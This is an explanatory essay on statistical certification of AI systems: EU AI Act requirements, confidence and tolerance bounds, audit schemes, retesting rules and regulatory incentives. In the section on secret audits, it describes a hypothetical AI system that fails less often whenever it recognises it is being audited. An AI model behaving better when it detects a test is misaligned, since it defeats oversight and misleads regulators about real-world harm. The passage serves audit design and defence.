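The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the first comprehensive binding law on AI. "High-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and the courts, must pass a conformity assessment before their providers can put them on the market. Under Article 9, the provider must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" it defined beforehand. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

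Levy and Perl point out that neither article specifies what form the evidence must take. The provider chooses the norm, and the articles set no confidence level for showing that the system meets it. The provider could therefore simply compare the observed rate with the norm.

The Act is also vague about the population. Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative. Nessler and colleagues argued that this wording, in the 2023 draft, means nothing unless the tester draws the data at random from a well-defined distribution after the model has been trained. Two years later, the certification company TÜV Austria and its research partners still found no exact definition of representativeness for such data. Their white paper, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), also reported that the European standards meant to supply the details were unfinished,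 so no detailed conformity assessment scheme existed.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Other official documents leave the same choices open. The voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to define their own risk tolerance. The international standard ISO/IEC 25059 lists quality characteristics for AI systems, but *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) points out that its users have to supply the metrics and thresholds.

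### Laws that rely on company frameworks

Lawmakers regulate the most capable general-purpose models partly through safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. A developer can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate them. SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, which they define as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for the severity of the harm but not for its probability.

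These laws would give some force to a maximum harm rate if a framework contained one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for such limits in twelve companies' frameworks. No company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability either. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

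Companies have revised their frameworks since then. But in July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, still found that the thresholds of leading developers differed substantially and that outsiders would struggle to verify whether a model had crossed one. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they propose a common limit on the additional harm that a model is expected to cause. For each type of attack, the expected harm per year is

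$$N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the harm from each success. The additional harm is the difference between this figure with and without AI.

A test of the model provides evidence only about $P$. Suppose an auditor shows with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, and each success causes $10,000 in harm. With a million attempts a year, the expected harm is at most $10 million. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, the limit rises to $100 million, even though the model and its certificate haven't changed.

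The other inputs are also much less certain than $P$. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe the parameter values in their cyber model as illustrative and conclude that the evidence on biological risk is too limited for a numerical estimate. Regulators could use the formula to work out what norm a given amount of harm implies, but they would first need better data on attackers.

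### The TÜV Austria scheme

TÜV Austria has used its audit catalogue on several AI systems in production. The catalogue builds on the three elements that Nessler and colleagues proposed in 2023: a defined population of use, minimum performance requirements, and a statistical test on independent random samples.

Schweighofer and colleagues divide the definition of the population into three parts. The developer describes how the system's inputs arise in practice, the technical conditions they must meet (such as camera settings), and a sampling strategy detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the test.

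One proposal gives the example of a system that detects scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. If an auditor samples parts at random from production, the system can reach 80% accuracy while misjudging every red part. If the auditor samples equal numbers of each colour, the system must be right on at least 60% of red parts to reach 80% accuracy. But a system that is right on every blue part and 60% of red ones would be 92% accurate in production, so the equal sample understates its average performance there. The certificate has to name the sampling strategy because each strategy measures a different average.

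The white paper's statistical test is the confidence-bound test of a norm, applied to accuracy instead of harm. In its example, a classifier has to be more than 90% accurate, and the auditor allows a 5% chance of approving one that isn't.

| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | 95% lower bound | Chance of doing this well at exactly 90% | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94 of 100 | 94% | 88.5% | 11.7% | Fail |
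| 188 of 200 | 94% | 90.4% | 3.2% | Pass |

With 200 samples, the lowest passing score is 188 correct. A classifier with a true accuracy of 94% would reach that score only about 58% of the time, so its developer would need a longer test to be reasonably sure of passing.

Most systems have to meet several requirements, and the catalogue limits the chance of any false positive among all the tests. One way to do this is to divide the allowed error by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With ten harm categories, a norm of 1 in 1,000 for each and an overall error of 5%, each category would need 5,296 clean trials instead of 2,995.

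This correction is unnecessary if the auditor issues a certificate only when the system passes every test. To be certified, a system that breaches a requirement would have to pass the test for that requirement, which happens at most 5% of the time even without the correction. The auditor needs the correction when certifying each category separately, because a developer could advertise whichever categories happened to pass.

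The independence of the sample is easier to lose than it seems. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia, developed using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its developers first split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both the training and the validation data, and the model learned to recognise features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's X-rays in only one of the two sets, the measured performance dropped. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because, once developers have a commercial reason to pass a known test, nobody can rule out that information from it has reached the training process.

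Even a careful description of the population leaves some room for interpretation. Schweighofer and colleagues accept this and interpret the description as an "average informed user" would, a standard they borrow from product liability law. That standard may work for painted metal parts, but informed users could disagree widely about what counts as a normal request to a general-purpose chatbot.

The catalogue's certificate is therefore a confidence bound on average performance over a described population. The thresholds come from the business case, legal obligations and a risk analysis. Schweighofer and colleagues base the significance level on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to accept, although a false approval may harm other people.

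### Certifying one failure in a billion

In Levy and Perl's two-stage framework, a public authority chooses the norm instead. The authority first sets a maximum failure probability and a range of input variations that the system must tolerate, such as changes in phrasing or sensor noise. The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate, again a confidence bound, and receives a certificate if that bound is at or below the maximum.

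They suggest that a developer could certify a failure probability of one in a billion at 99% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. They don't give the result. For $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, the inequality puts the upper bound at the observed average plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Even if every trial is clean, this margin has to shrink to one in a billion, which requires

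$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

trials. The exact binomial bound requires about 4.6 billion. At a million trials a second, the binomial test would take about 77 minutes and the Hoeffding test about 73,000 years.

The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable results possible, which occur when half the trials fail. The binomial bound accounts for the fact that results vary very little when failures are very rare. The gap is also large for ordinary norms. Certifying a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure using the binomial bound, and about 1.5 million using Hoeffding's. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough.

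#### The assumption of normal scores

The framework uses a method called RoMA to estimate the failure rate around each input. A classifier gives every possible answer a confidence score. RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one input, such as a photograph, and records each copy's highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses the normal curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a set threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds Hoeffding's margin.

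The normal curve lets RoMA report very small probabilities from small samples. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the mean score, the curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, and 1,000 changed inputs are enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation. But suppose 1 change in 10,000 triggers an unrelated fault that always produces a wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 would miss it about 90% of the time, and the sampled scores could still fit a normal curve. The true failure rate would then be about 100,000 times the reported one. Hoeffding's margin doesn't cover this error, because it accounts only for chance in which inputs were drawn.

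In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exactly calculated values. In a test of a language model on text with typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate for a quick estimate, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the harm rate that the regulator in the running example allows, and an estimate with that much error cannot support a claimed rate of one in a billion.

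The scores of language models often fail the normality test when the inputs contain typing errors. Levy and Perl say that the method can't provide a formal certificate in that case, and suggest changing the set of variations until the scores look normal, for example by replacing words with synonyms. The certificate would then not cover typing errors, even though users would still make them.

#### The braking example

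Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They set the limit at one failure per billion operating hours and divide it among sources of error such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs. If glare is present 1% of the time, for instance, 50 failures per billion hours of glare would use up half the limit. The limit applies to the average over all operating hours, so someone who often drives into a low sun would face a much higher risk than the certified limit.

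The limit in the example applies to an hour of driving, but the test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a single misread image could cause a failure, the permitted failure rate per image would be about 1 in 100 trillion. A real braking system might combine several images before acting, but the certificate would still need a stated way to convert one rate into the other.

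The test also starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, the calculation excludes that photograph, however dangerous the error would be on the road.

Levy and Perl describe the case as a proof of concept that shows how the steps fit together. They report no sample size, measured failure rate or test of a real braking system, and the case provides no evidence that any system could pass.

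The first stage doesn't depend on RoMA. An authority could set the norm and have an auditor draw one image and one random variation at a time, recording only whether the network detects the pedestrian. The auditor could then compute an exact binomial bound from these yes-or-no results without assuming that scores are normally distributed. The trials would also include photographs that the network misclassifies even before they are varied. The test would still be impractical for a norm of one in a billion, because it would require billions of independent images.

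Levy and Perl also want anyone to be able to repeat the test to confirm or defeat the certificate. Even a model well within the norm can fail a zero-failure test by chance, so a single failed repetition isn't enough to defeat the certificate. To show that a certified model breaches the norm, a challenger would need a lower confidence limit on its harm rate that is above the norm, as the US Environmental Protection Agency requires before it declares a groundwater violation.

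### Certificates based on an index or a score

Albertini and colleagues turn a confidence interval into a single number for company managers. The company sets a minimum performance level $L$, measures the system's average performance $M$ on a sample, and finds the lower end $B$ of a 95% interval by repeatedly resampling the results. The capability index is

$$\frac{M-L}{M-B}.$$

The index is at least 1 exactly when $B$ is at or above $L$, so requiring an index of at least 1 is the same as requiring the lower confidence limit to meet the norm.

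One of their two cases is a system that estimates free space on the cargo decks of offshore platforms. It had to give an acceptable estimate for at least 70% of images, and did so for 35 of 42, or 83%. The resampled interval ran from 71.4% to 92.9%, which gave an index of 1.12, and they judged that the company could consider deploying the system. With an exact two-sided interval, the lower limit would be 68.6% and the index about 0.91, which is unacceptable on their scale. With an exact one-sided bound, the lower limit would be 71.0% and the system would pass. A rule based on this index would have to specify how to calculate the interval, or borderline systems would pass or fail depending on the software.

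The index has a bigger problem when a test finds no harm. Every resample of harmless results is also harmless, so the interval has zero width and the formula divides by zero. An auditor couldn't use the index in the running example, where all 3,000 responses were harmless.

The index also changes with the number of images tested. If the cargo system had been right on 140 of 168 images, the same 83%, the narrower interval would have raised the index above 2, which Albertini and colleagues call excellent. Factories use a similar index that compares the limit with the spread of individual products. That spread doesn't shrink when an inspector measures more products, so the factory index helps in judging what share of them fall within the limit. The AI version reflects only how precisely the tester knows the average, so a high value doesn't mean that the system performs consistently.

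*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes a certificate for a score that combines accuracy, robustness and explainability. The certificate records the model version, the test data, the score and its confidence interval, and carries a signature and an expiry date. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval lies above a threshold, a fail if the whole interval lies below it, and undecided otherwise.

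In one example, one program decides whether an AI agent may take an action, and another checks afterwards whether the action matched the permission. The combined score is 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The system passes at a threshold of 0.75 and is undecided at 0.80.

Sokolov and colleagues are mainly concerned that the components of such a score have related errors because they share the same test data. If an auditor treated the two programs' errors as unrelated, the interval would run from 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% narrower, and the system would pass at a threshold of 0.77 instead of being undecided. In their simulations, intervals that ignored such relationships contained the true score between 80% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the scenario, instead of the intended 95%.

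The method fixes the width of the interval, but the score isn't a harm rate. A regulator can't tell from 0.808 how often the agent would take an unauthorised action, and a system could make up for lower accuracy with greater robustness. The example uses 1,000 simulated episodes, 492 of which contain a deliberate fault, so it doesn't represent ordinary use. The 90-day expiry and the undecided verdict would be just as useful on a certificate for a harm rate.

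### What developers report

Kaur proposes a reporting template for red-team tests that find no harm, to be completed separately for each model and harm category. Its 22 fields include:

- the trial unit, the number of trials and the number of harmful results
- the number of responses to each prompt and the correlation between them
- an exact 95% upper bound and a second bound that allows for the correlation
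- how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and against an acceptable one
- the strongest claim that the test supports

For the running example, the auditor would enter 3,000 trials, no harmful responses, one response per prompt and an upper bound of 0.0998%. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 is about 4.5 times as likely to produce this result as one with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The strongest claim the auditor could make is that the test has at most a 5% chance of approving a model that exceeds a norm of 1 in 1,000.

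Under the template, the developer must state when a harm is too rare to certify with prompts and name the other evidence it relies on. The developer is also asked to report how far the test prompts are from those in real use. But the template has no field for a publicly set norm, so a reader could see what a test supports without knowing whether that is good enough.

A few of these fields would greatly improve current system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Kaur's review found that developers' disclosures rarely give exact counts of both harms and trials. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 does give a margin of error for its harmless response rate, but Stelling and colleagues found no numerical safeguard threshold to compare that rate with in Anthropic's framework or any other company's. The card can't serve as a certificate until someone sets a norm for that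 rate.

### The claim behind each proposal

| Proposal | What it limits | Who sets the limit | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TÜV Austria catalogue | Average performance over a defined population | Developer, from a risk analysis | Fixed before testing, typically 95% |
| Levy and Perl | Average failure rate under random variations | Public authority | 99% in their example |
| Albertini and colleagues | Average performance | The company | 95% interval |
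| Sokolov and colleagues | A combined score | Whoever relies on the score | 95% interval |
| Kaur | Harm rate in one category | Nobody | 95% |
| Anterola and colleagues | Expected additional harm per year | A common limit for all companies | None stated |

Each proposal concerns an average, a score built from averages, or an expected total. None limits the share of deployments with a high harm rate, so a model could satisfy any of them while a small group of customers received most of the harm.

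Levy and Perl's method, gRoMA, comes closest to measuring such a share, because it estimates a separate failure rate for each image before averaging the rates. If those estimates were accurate, the highest of 299 would be a tolerance bound covering 99% of images with 95% confidence.

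## Which form a rule should adopt

Few authors compare the two forms directly. Levy and Perl, and Nessler and colleagues, argue for testing an AI system against a stated failure rate or performance level. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* recommends tolerance intervals for safety decisions, and Pál and Makai criticise them. Both of these papers are about computer models of engineered systems. None of the four discusses certifying a share of AI deployments, so the case for a rule of that form has to draw on other fields and on the arithmetic.

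### The case for a norm on the average

A confidence bound needs a public norm to test against. Levy and Perl compare such a norm to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some drivers who obey it will still crash. Once an authority publishes the norm, everyone can see how much risk a certificate accepts.

However, such norms are often missing, as Levy and Perl themselves point out, and companies then set their own. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers guidance on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It lists confidence bounds on harm rates among the useful methods, but in its worked example, a system passes because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate based on 9 failures in 50 trials, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.29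 and the system would fail. Missing norms are still no reason to prefer a tolerance bound, because a share requirement needs both a limit on each deployment's harm rate and a share of deployments that must meet it.

Another argument for using an average is that total harm equals the number of uses multiplied by the average rate. But an average can hide a high rate in one group. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes certifying a failure rate under a declared mix of uses, and calculates what such a certificate can miss. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a group that makes up 1% of traffic has a failure rate of 15% while everyone else has a rate of 2%. The average is 2.13%, so an audit of 400 trials passes the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost always passes it, because a larger audit only estimates the average more precisely.

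Finally, the test limits the chance of false approval, for example to 5%, but only for the mix of requests that the auditor sampled. A developer who describes that mix has an incentive to favour easy requests. deVadoss simulated 500 systems, each used in eight contexts with different failure rates. Among systems that exceeded the permitted failure rate, honest descriptions led to a false certificate 0.2% of the time. When developers overstated the share of safer contexts, the figure rose to 46%.

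deVadoss would charge developers a penalty based on the squared differences between the declared mix and the mix in real traffic logs. Let $k$ be the number of contexts, $V$ the certificate's value to the developer and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. For a developer who maximises profit, the true failure rate can then exceed the rate under the declared mix by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\max}-p_{\min})\sqrt{kV/\lambda},$$

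where $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the failure rates in the worst and best contexts. In the simulations, a weight of ten times the certificate's value brought false certificates back down to 0.2%. The proven limit is much weaker. With eight contexts and failure rates from 1% to 12%, the same weight still allows a gap of 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the 5% limit itself. Reducing the gap to 0.1 points would take a weight of 24,200 times the certificate's value.

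An auditor can avoid relying on the declared mix by checking real traffic in secret. Before the responses arrive, the auditor randomly chooses which ones to check and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which the auditor can reveal later but can't change. This also protects against systems that behave better when they recognise a test. deVadoss considers a system that fails 6% of the time but cuts its failures by 60% whenever it recognises an audit. If it always recognises ordinary audits, it passes 74% of them but only 0.2% of secret ones. The method needs real traffic and an independent judge of the results, so it suits renewing a certificate better than granting a first approval. The simulations and calculations involve no real AI system, so they show how the mechanisms work but not how often developers would cheat.

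### The case for a share requirement

Each person uses a particular deployment, so low harm rates in other deployments don't protect them. For the same reason, the rules for aircraft alloys and workplace air set bounds that a specified share of cases must meet. deVadoss argues that rules for decisions about individuals should either require audits of subgroups or state that the guarantee covers only the average.

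Businesses that buy access to a model need assurance about their own product. If at most 5% of deployments exceed a harm rate of 1%, a randomly chosen buyer's deployment has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. But a buyer can't tell from the certificate whether theirs does. They can learn more by testing their own traffic, since 299 random responses with no harm give 95% confidence that the deployment's harm rate is below 1%. A tolerance bound is therefore most useful to buyers who can't run such a test or must choose a supplier before they have any traffic.

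The main weakness of a share requirement is that it doesn't limit harm in the uncovered share, however small. Auditors also can't draw a random sample of future deployments before launch. They could sample the previous model's customers, or the developer could first release the new model to a random group of customers, but neither sample would include kinds of business that sign up later. New uses can also invalidate an average, but because a share requirement counts customers, many small firms can make a model fail it while sending too little traffic to change the average.

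Testing a share also takes more interactions. The plan for certifying that at most 5% of deployments exceed a 1% harm rate took 61,000 interactions, compared with 2,995 for a clean test of the 0.1% average norm. deVadoss calculates that certifying one group against the 5% limit takes 312 trials from that group. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, this means 31,200 trials in all when the auditor samples all traffic and waits for members of the group to appear. An auditor who can identify the group in advance needs only the 312.

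### Four cases

Suppose a hospital commissions a tool that recommends drug doses, and nobody else uses it. A share of deployments has no meaning when there is only one, so the regulator should set a norm for harm per patient and test it with a confidence bound. Meeting a norm of 1% takes 299 test patients with no harmful recommendation. But the test may provide little evidence about particular groups. If children make up 1% of 3,000 test patients, there are only about 30 of them, and finding no harm among 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the harm rate for children. The regulator could then approve the tool for adults only. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* similarly suggests that regulators bar models from uses where estimates of risk are highly uncertain.

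A tolerance bound can still help the hospital if the auditor measures the size of each dosing error. If the auditor samples 299 patients at random, the hospital can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all patients have errors no larger than the largest one in the sample. The hospital then knows how far wrong a dose is likely to be, which it can't learn from a count of harms.

A general assistant might be one product with 100 million users. A certificate covering 95% of them would leave out 5 million people, and most users have too few conversations for anyone to estimate their individual harm rates. It is more practical to set an average norm for each type of harm and test it on real conversations. Groups at particular risk, such as teenagers, need separate norms. If the developer can identify their conversations in its logs, the auditor can sample them directly.

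A share requirement is most useful for a model resold to thousands of firms. The developer has a list of customers to sample from, many of them send enough traffic to test, and their products differ. The total amount of harm still matters to the public, so a regulator also has the most reason here to require both an average and a share.

Neither form can certify that a catastrophic harm is rare enough. Suppose people use a model 10 billion times a year and the regulator would accept one catastrophe a century. The norm is then one catastrophe per trillion uses, and a confidence bound would require about 3 trillion trials without a catastrophe. A tolerance bound doesn't help because all the danger could lie in the share it leaves uncovered.

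Finding a failure is much more informative here than finding none. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 with a rate half as high. After 520 clean prompts, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by only 0.3%, but one harmful output in 520 nearly doubles them. Testers should therefore keep looking for catastrophic failures. To approve a model, however, a regulator needs other evidence, such as proof that it lacks the dangerous capability or that its safeguards hold against skilled attackers.

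### Requiring both

Suppose the regulator of the resold model requires an average harm rate of at most 0.1%, and also that at most 5% of deployments exceed 1%. The first requirement limits harm in the 5% of deployments that the second leaves uncapped, because a mean rate above 2% in the worst 5% would push the overall average above 0.1% even if the other deployments caused no harm. It would also exclude the concentrated fleet described earlier, which meets the second requirement even though 80 customers have a harm rate of 5%.

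The share requirement adds less than it seems to. An average of 0.1% already implies that at most 10% of deployments have a rate of 1% or more, so the share requirement only halves that maximum. If its limit were 2% instead of 1%, it would add almost nothing. The regulator could get the same protection by lowering the average norm to 0.05%, which would require testing about 38,900 responses and allowing at most 12 failures. But the lower norm would exclude a model with a harm rate of 0.08% in every deployment, even though that model meets both original requirements.

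The table shows how four fleets fare when the auditor tests both requirements on separate samples. For the average test, the auditor draws 19,439 responses and allows up to 12 harmful ones. For the share test, the auditor draws 61 deployments with 1,000 responses each, and allows up to four harmful responses per deployment.

| Fleet | Harm rates | Meets both requirements | Passes average test | Passes share test | Passes both |
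| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | All at 0.05% | Yes | 82% | 99% | 81% |
| Uneven | 2% at 2%, the rest at 0.01% | Yes | 82% | 29% | 24% |
| Few severe | 2% at 6%, the rest at zero | No, the average is 0.12% | 0.8% | 29% | 0.2% |
| Many moderate | 6% at 1.1%, the rest at zero | No, 6% exceed 1% | 48% | 2% | 1% |

Adding a requirement can't raise the chance of false approval above 5%, because a fleet that breaches a requirement must still pass the test for it. But it can raise the chance of false refusal to as much as the sum of the two tests' separate rates. The even fleet is hardly affected, but the uneven fleet fails 76% of the time despite meeting both requirements, usually because the auditor draws one of its few bad deployments.

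An auditor can raise the uneven fleet's overall chance of passing to 56% by drawing 186 deployments and allowing up to four of them to have more than four harmful responses. The chance of false approval stays within 5%, but the share test then needs three times as many responses. If the regulator won't pay for the longer test, developers will have to keep the harm rate below 1% in almost every deployment to be reasonably sure of approval, which is much stricter than the written rule.

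### Who bears the burden of proof

With either form, the regulator has to decide what to presume before seeing the evidence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that a developer presumed to comply gains nothing by handing over evidence that might show otherwise, but if the auditor presumes noncompliance, the developer has a reason to provide enough evidence to change the auditor's mind. The adaptive audits of Zhou and colleagues also start from a presumption against the system, namely that the auditor's search will eventually find a failure mode.

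Developers know their systems best and want to sell them, so they should bear the burden of proof at approval. The regulator should bear it when revoking a certificate, because revocation disrupts people who already depend on the product. The US groundwater rules also shift the burden at enforcement, requiring positive evidence of a violation before the regulator can order a clean-up.

The two presumptions leave a wide range of results in which neither side can prove its case. With 3,000 responses and a norm of 0.1%, that range is one to six harmful responses, because a developer needs zero to win approval and a regulator needs at least seven to prove a breach with 95% confidence. A model with a harm rate of twice the norm would produce seven or more only 39% of the time, so a regulator relying on single audits of this size would usually miss the breach.

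Expiry dates can close much of this gap. deVadoss proposes that each certificate expire after a stated period and that operating without a new one count as a breach of duty. The developer then has to prove compliance again at each renewal, and the regulator has to prove a breach only if it wants to revoke a certificate early.

Before revoking a certificate, the regulator should consider what will replace the system. deVadoss describes a system whose failure rate has risen to 20%, with a fallback that fails 1% of the time. Switching to the fallback prevents an average of 0.19 failures per task, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of using the fallback for a task is less than 0.19 times the harm of a failure. A regulator who counted only failures would favour withdrawal however much of doctors' scarce time the fallback required.

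### Retesting until a pass

A test with a 5% chance of false approval gives little protection if developers can repeat it. A model with a harm rate exactly at the norm has about a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 independent tries. Repetition helps much worse models less, and a model with twice that harm rate has about a 3% chance of passing at least once in 14 tries of the 2,995-trial test.

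Banning retests would penalize developers of safe models. A model whose harm rate is a tenth of the norm fails the 2,995-trial test about 26% of the time, but fails two in a row only 7% of the time. A better rule would allow retests on fresh samples and count every attempt, including attempts on slightly altered versions.

A rule can account for repeated attempts by halving the allowed error each time, with 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and so on. The total chance of false approval never exceeds 5%, however many times the developer tries. At a norm of 0.1%, the first attempt requires 3,688 trials without harm, each further attempt adds about 693, and the tenth requires 9,923. A model whose harm rate is a tenth of the norm has a 69% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 37% chance on the tenth.

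deVadoss simulated 24 successive certifications with 400 trials each. In 70% of them the system was acceptable, and in the rest its failure rate was exactly at the limit. One of the methods tested was α-investing, which reduces the error allowance after each refusal and replenishes it after each certificate.

| Error allowed at each attempt | Sequences with a false certificate | Acceptable systems certified |
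| --- | --- | --- |
| Halved each time | 1% | 21% |
| 5% every time | 23% | 94% |
| α-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving performed badly at certifying acceptable systems partly because the audits stayed at 400 trials. By the last attempt, a system could pass only if it had no failures, and an acceptable system, which failed 2% of the time, averaged eight failures in 400 trials.

deVadoss leaves the choice of method to regulators, but suggests that what they care about is arguably the share of certified systems that are unacceptable, which α-investing is designed to limit. In this simulation, though, α-investing did worse than allowing 5% every time on both measures in the table, and its share of false certificates was also higher (2.7% against 1.6%, by deVadoss's measure). Its advantage is that its limit on that share would still hold if most applicants were bad. A regulator who needs to prevent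 even one false certificate should choose halving and require longer tests for later attempts.

A developer could also avoid these limits by splitting one product into many and claiming a separate error allowance for each. deVadoss suggests giving each firm a single allowance to divide among its products. The regulator would then have to know which firm is behind each application.

### When developers anticipate the rule

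The chance of false approval affects who applies in the first place. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, look for rules under which providers of non-compliant systems choose to stay out of the market and compliant ones choose to enter. In a simple version, a provider pays a fee $C$ to be tested and earns $R$ if approved. A provider whose system just breaches the norm has a probability α of passing, and therefore applies if

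$$\alpha R > C.$$

For example, if approval is worth $10 million and applying costs $100,000, a 5% chance of false approval gives a borderline bad application an expected payoff of $500,000 before the fee. To remove the incentive to apply, the regulator has to lower α to 1%, which raises the clean test from 2,995 trials to 4,603. A model at half the norm then passes only 10% of the time, but its provider still applies because the expected payoff is $1 million. If the regulator charges the fee for every attempt, a bad provider can't gain by retrying, because each attempt loses money on average.

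Singh and colleagues' main theorem is that a regulator's rewards can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one only if the set of non-compliant systems is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and convex here means that switching at random between non-compliant systems never produces a compliant one. In one of their simulations, a regulator compared a provider's results with each of three prohibited patterns separately. A provider that mixed the three patterns at random received a licence because its results looked different from each one.

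An average norm meets this condition, because a mixture of two systems whose harm rates are too high also has a rate that is too high. A share requirement also meets it if the auditor can measure each deployment's rate. Singh and colleagues warn that a checklist of several requirements usually fails it, as the combined rule above does. Suppose a developer randomly assigns half its customers to the model from the "few severe" fleet and the other half to the model from the "many moderate" fleet. The mixed fleet's average harm rate is 0.093%, and 4% of its deployments have rates above 1%, so it meets both requirements although neither original fleet does.

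If a reward depends on one randomly drawn deployment, its expected value for the mixed fleet is halfway between its expected values for the two bad fleets. A reward too low to attract either bad provider is therefore also too low to attract the compliant provider with the mixed fleet. Testing many deployments helps fleets that are well within both limits, such as the even fleet. But the mixed fleet would pass the two tests in the table only 0.8% of the time, less often than the "many moderate" fleet, which breaches the rule.

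Singh and colleagues suggest replacing such requirements with a single weighted one. For instance, the regulator could divide the average harm rate by 0.1%, divide the share of deployments above 1% by 5%, and require the two results to add up to at most 1. The even fleet would score 0.5 and the uneven fleet 0.9, so both would comply, but the mixed fleet would score 1.73 and would not. This rule is easier to enforce than the combined one because it is stricter, and it excludes some fleets that the regulator meant to allow.

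The theory assumes that providers know how safe their systems are and maximise expected profit. A provider that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and apply, so the regulator still needs a test that limits false approval. Singh and colleagues also warn that placing the burden of proof on providers may raise the cost of entering the market and favour large incumbents. Large fees have the same drawback, since a small provider with a safe model may not be able to afford to reapply if it is refused by chance.
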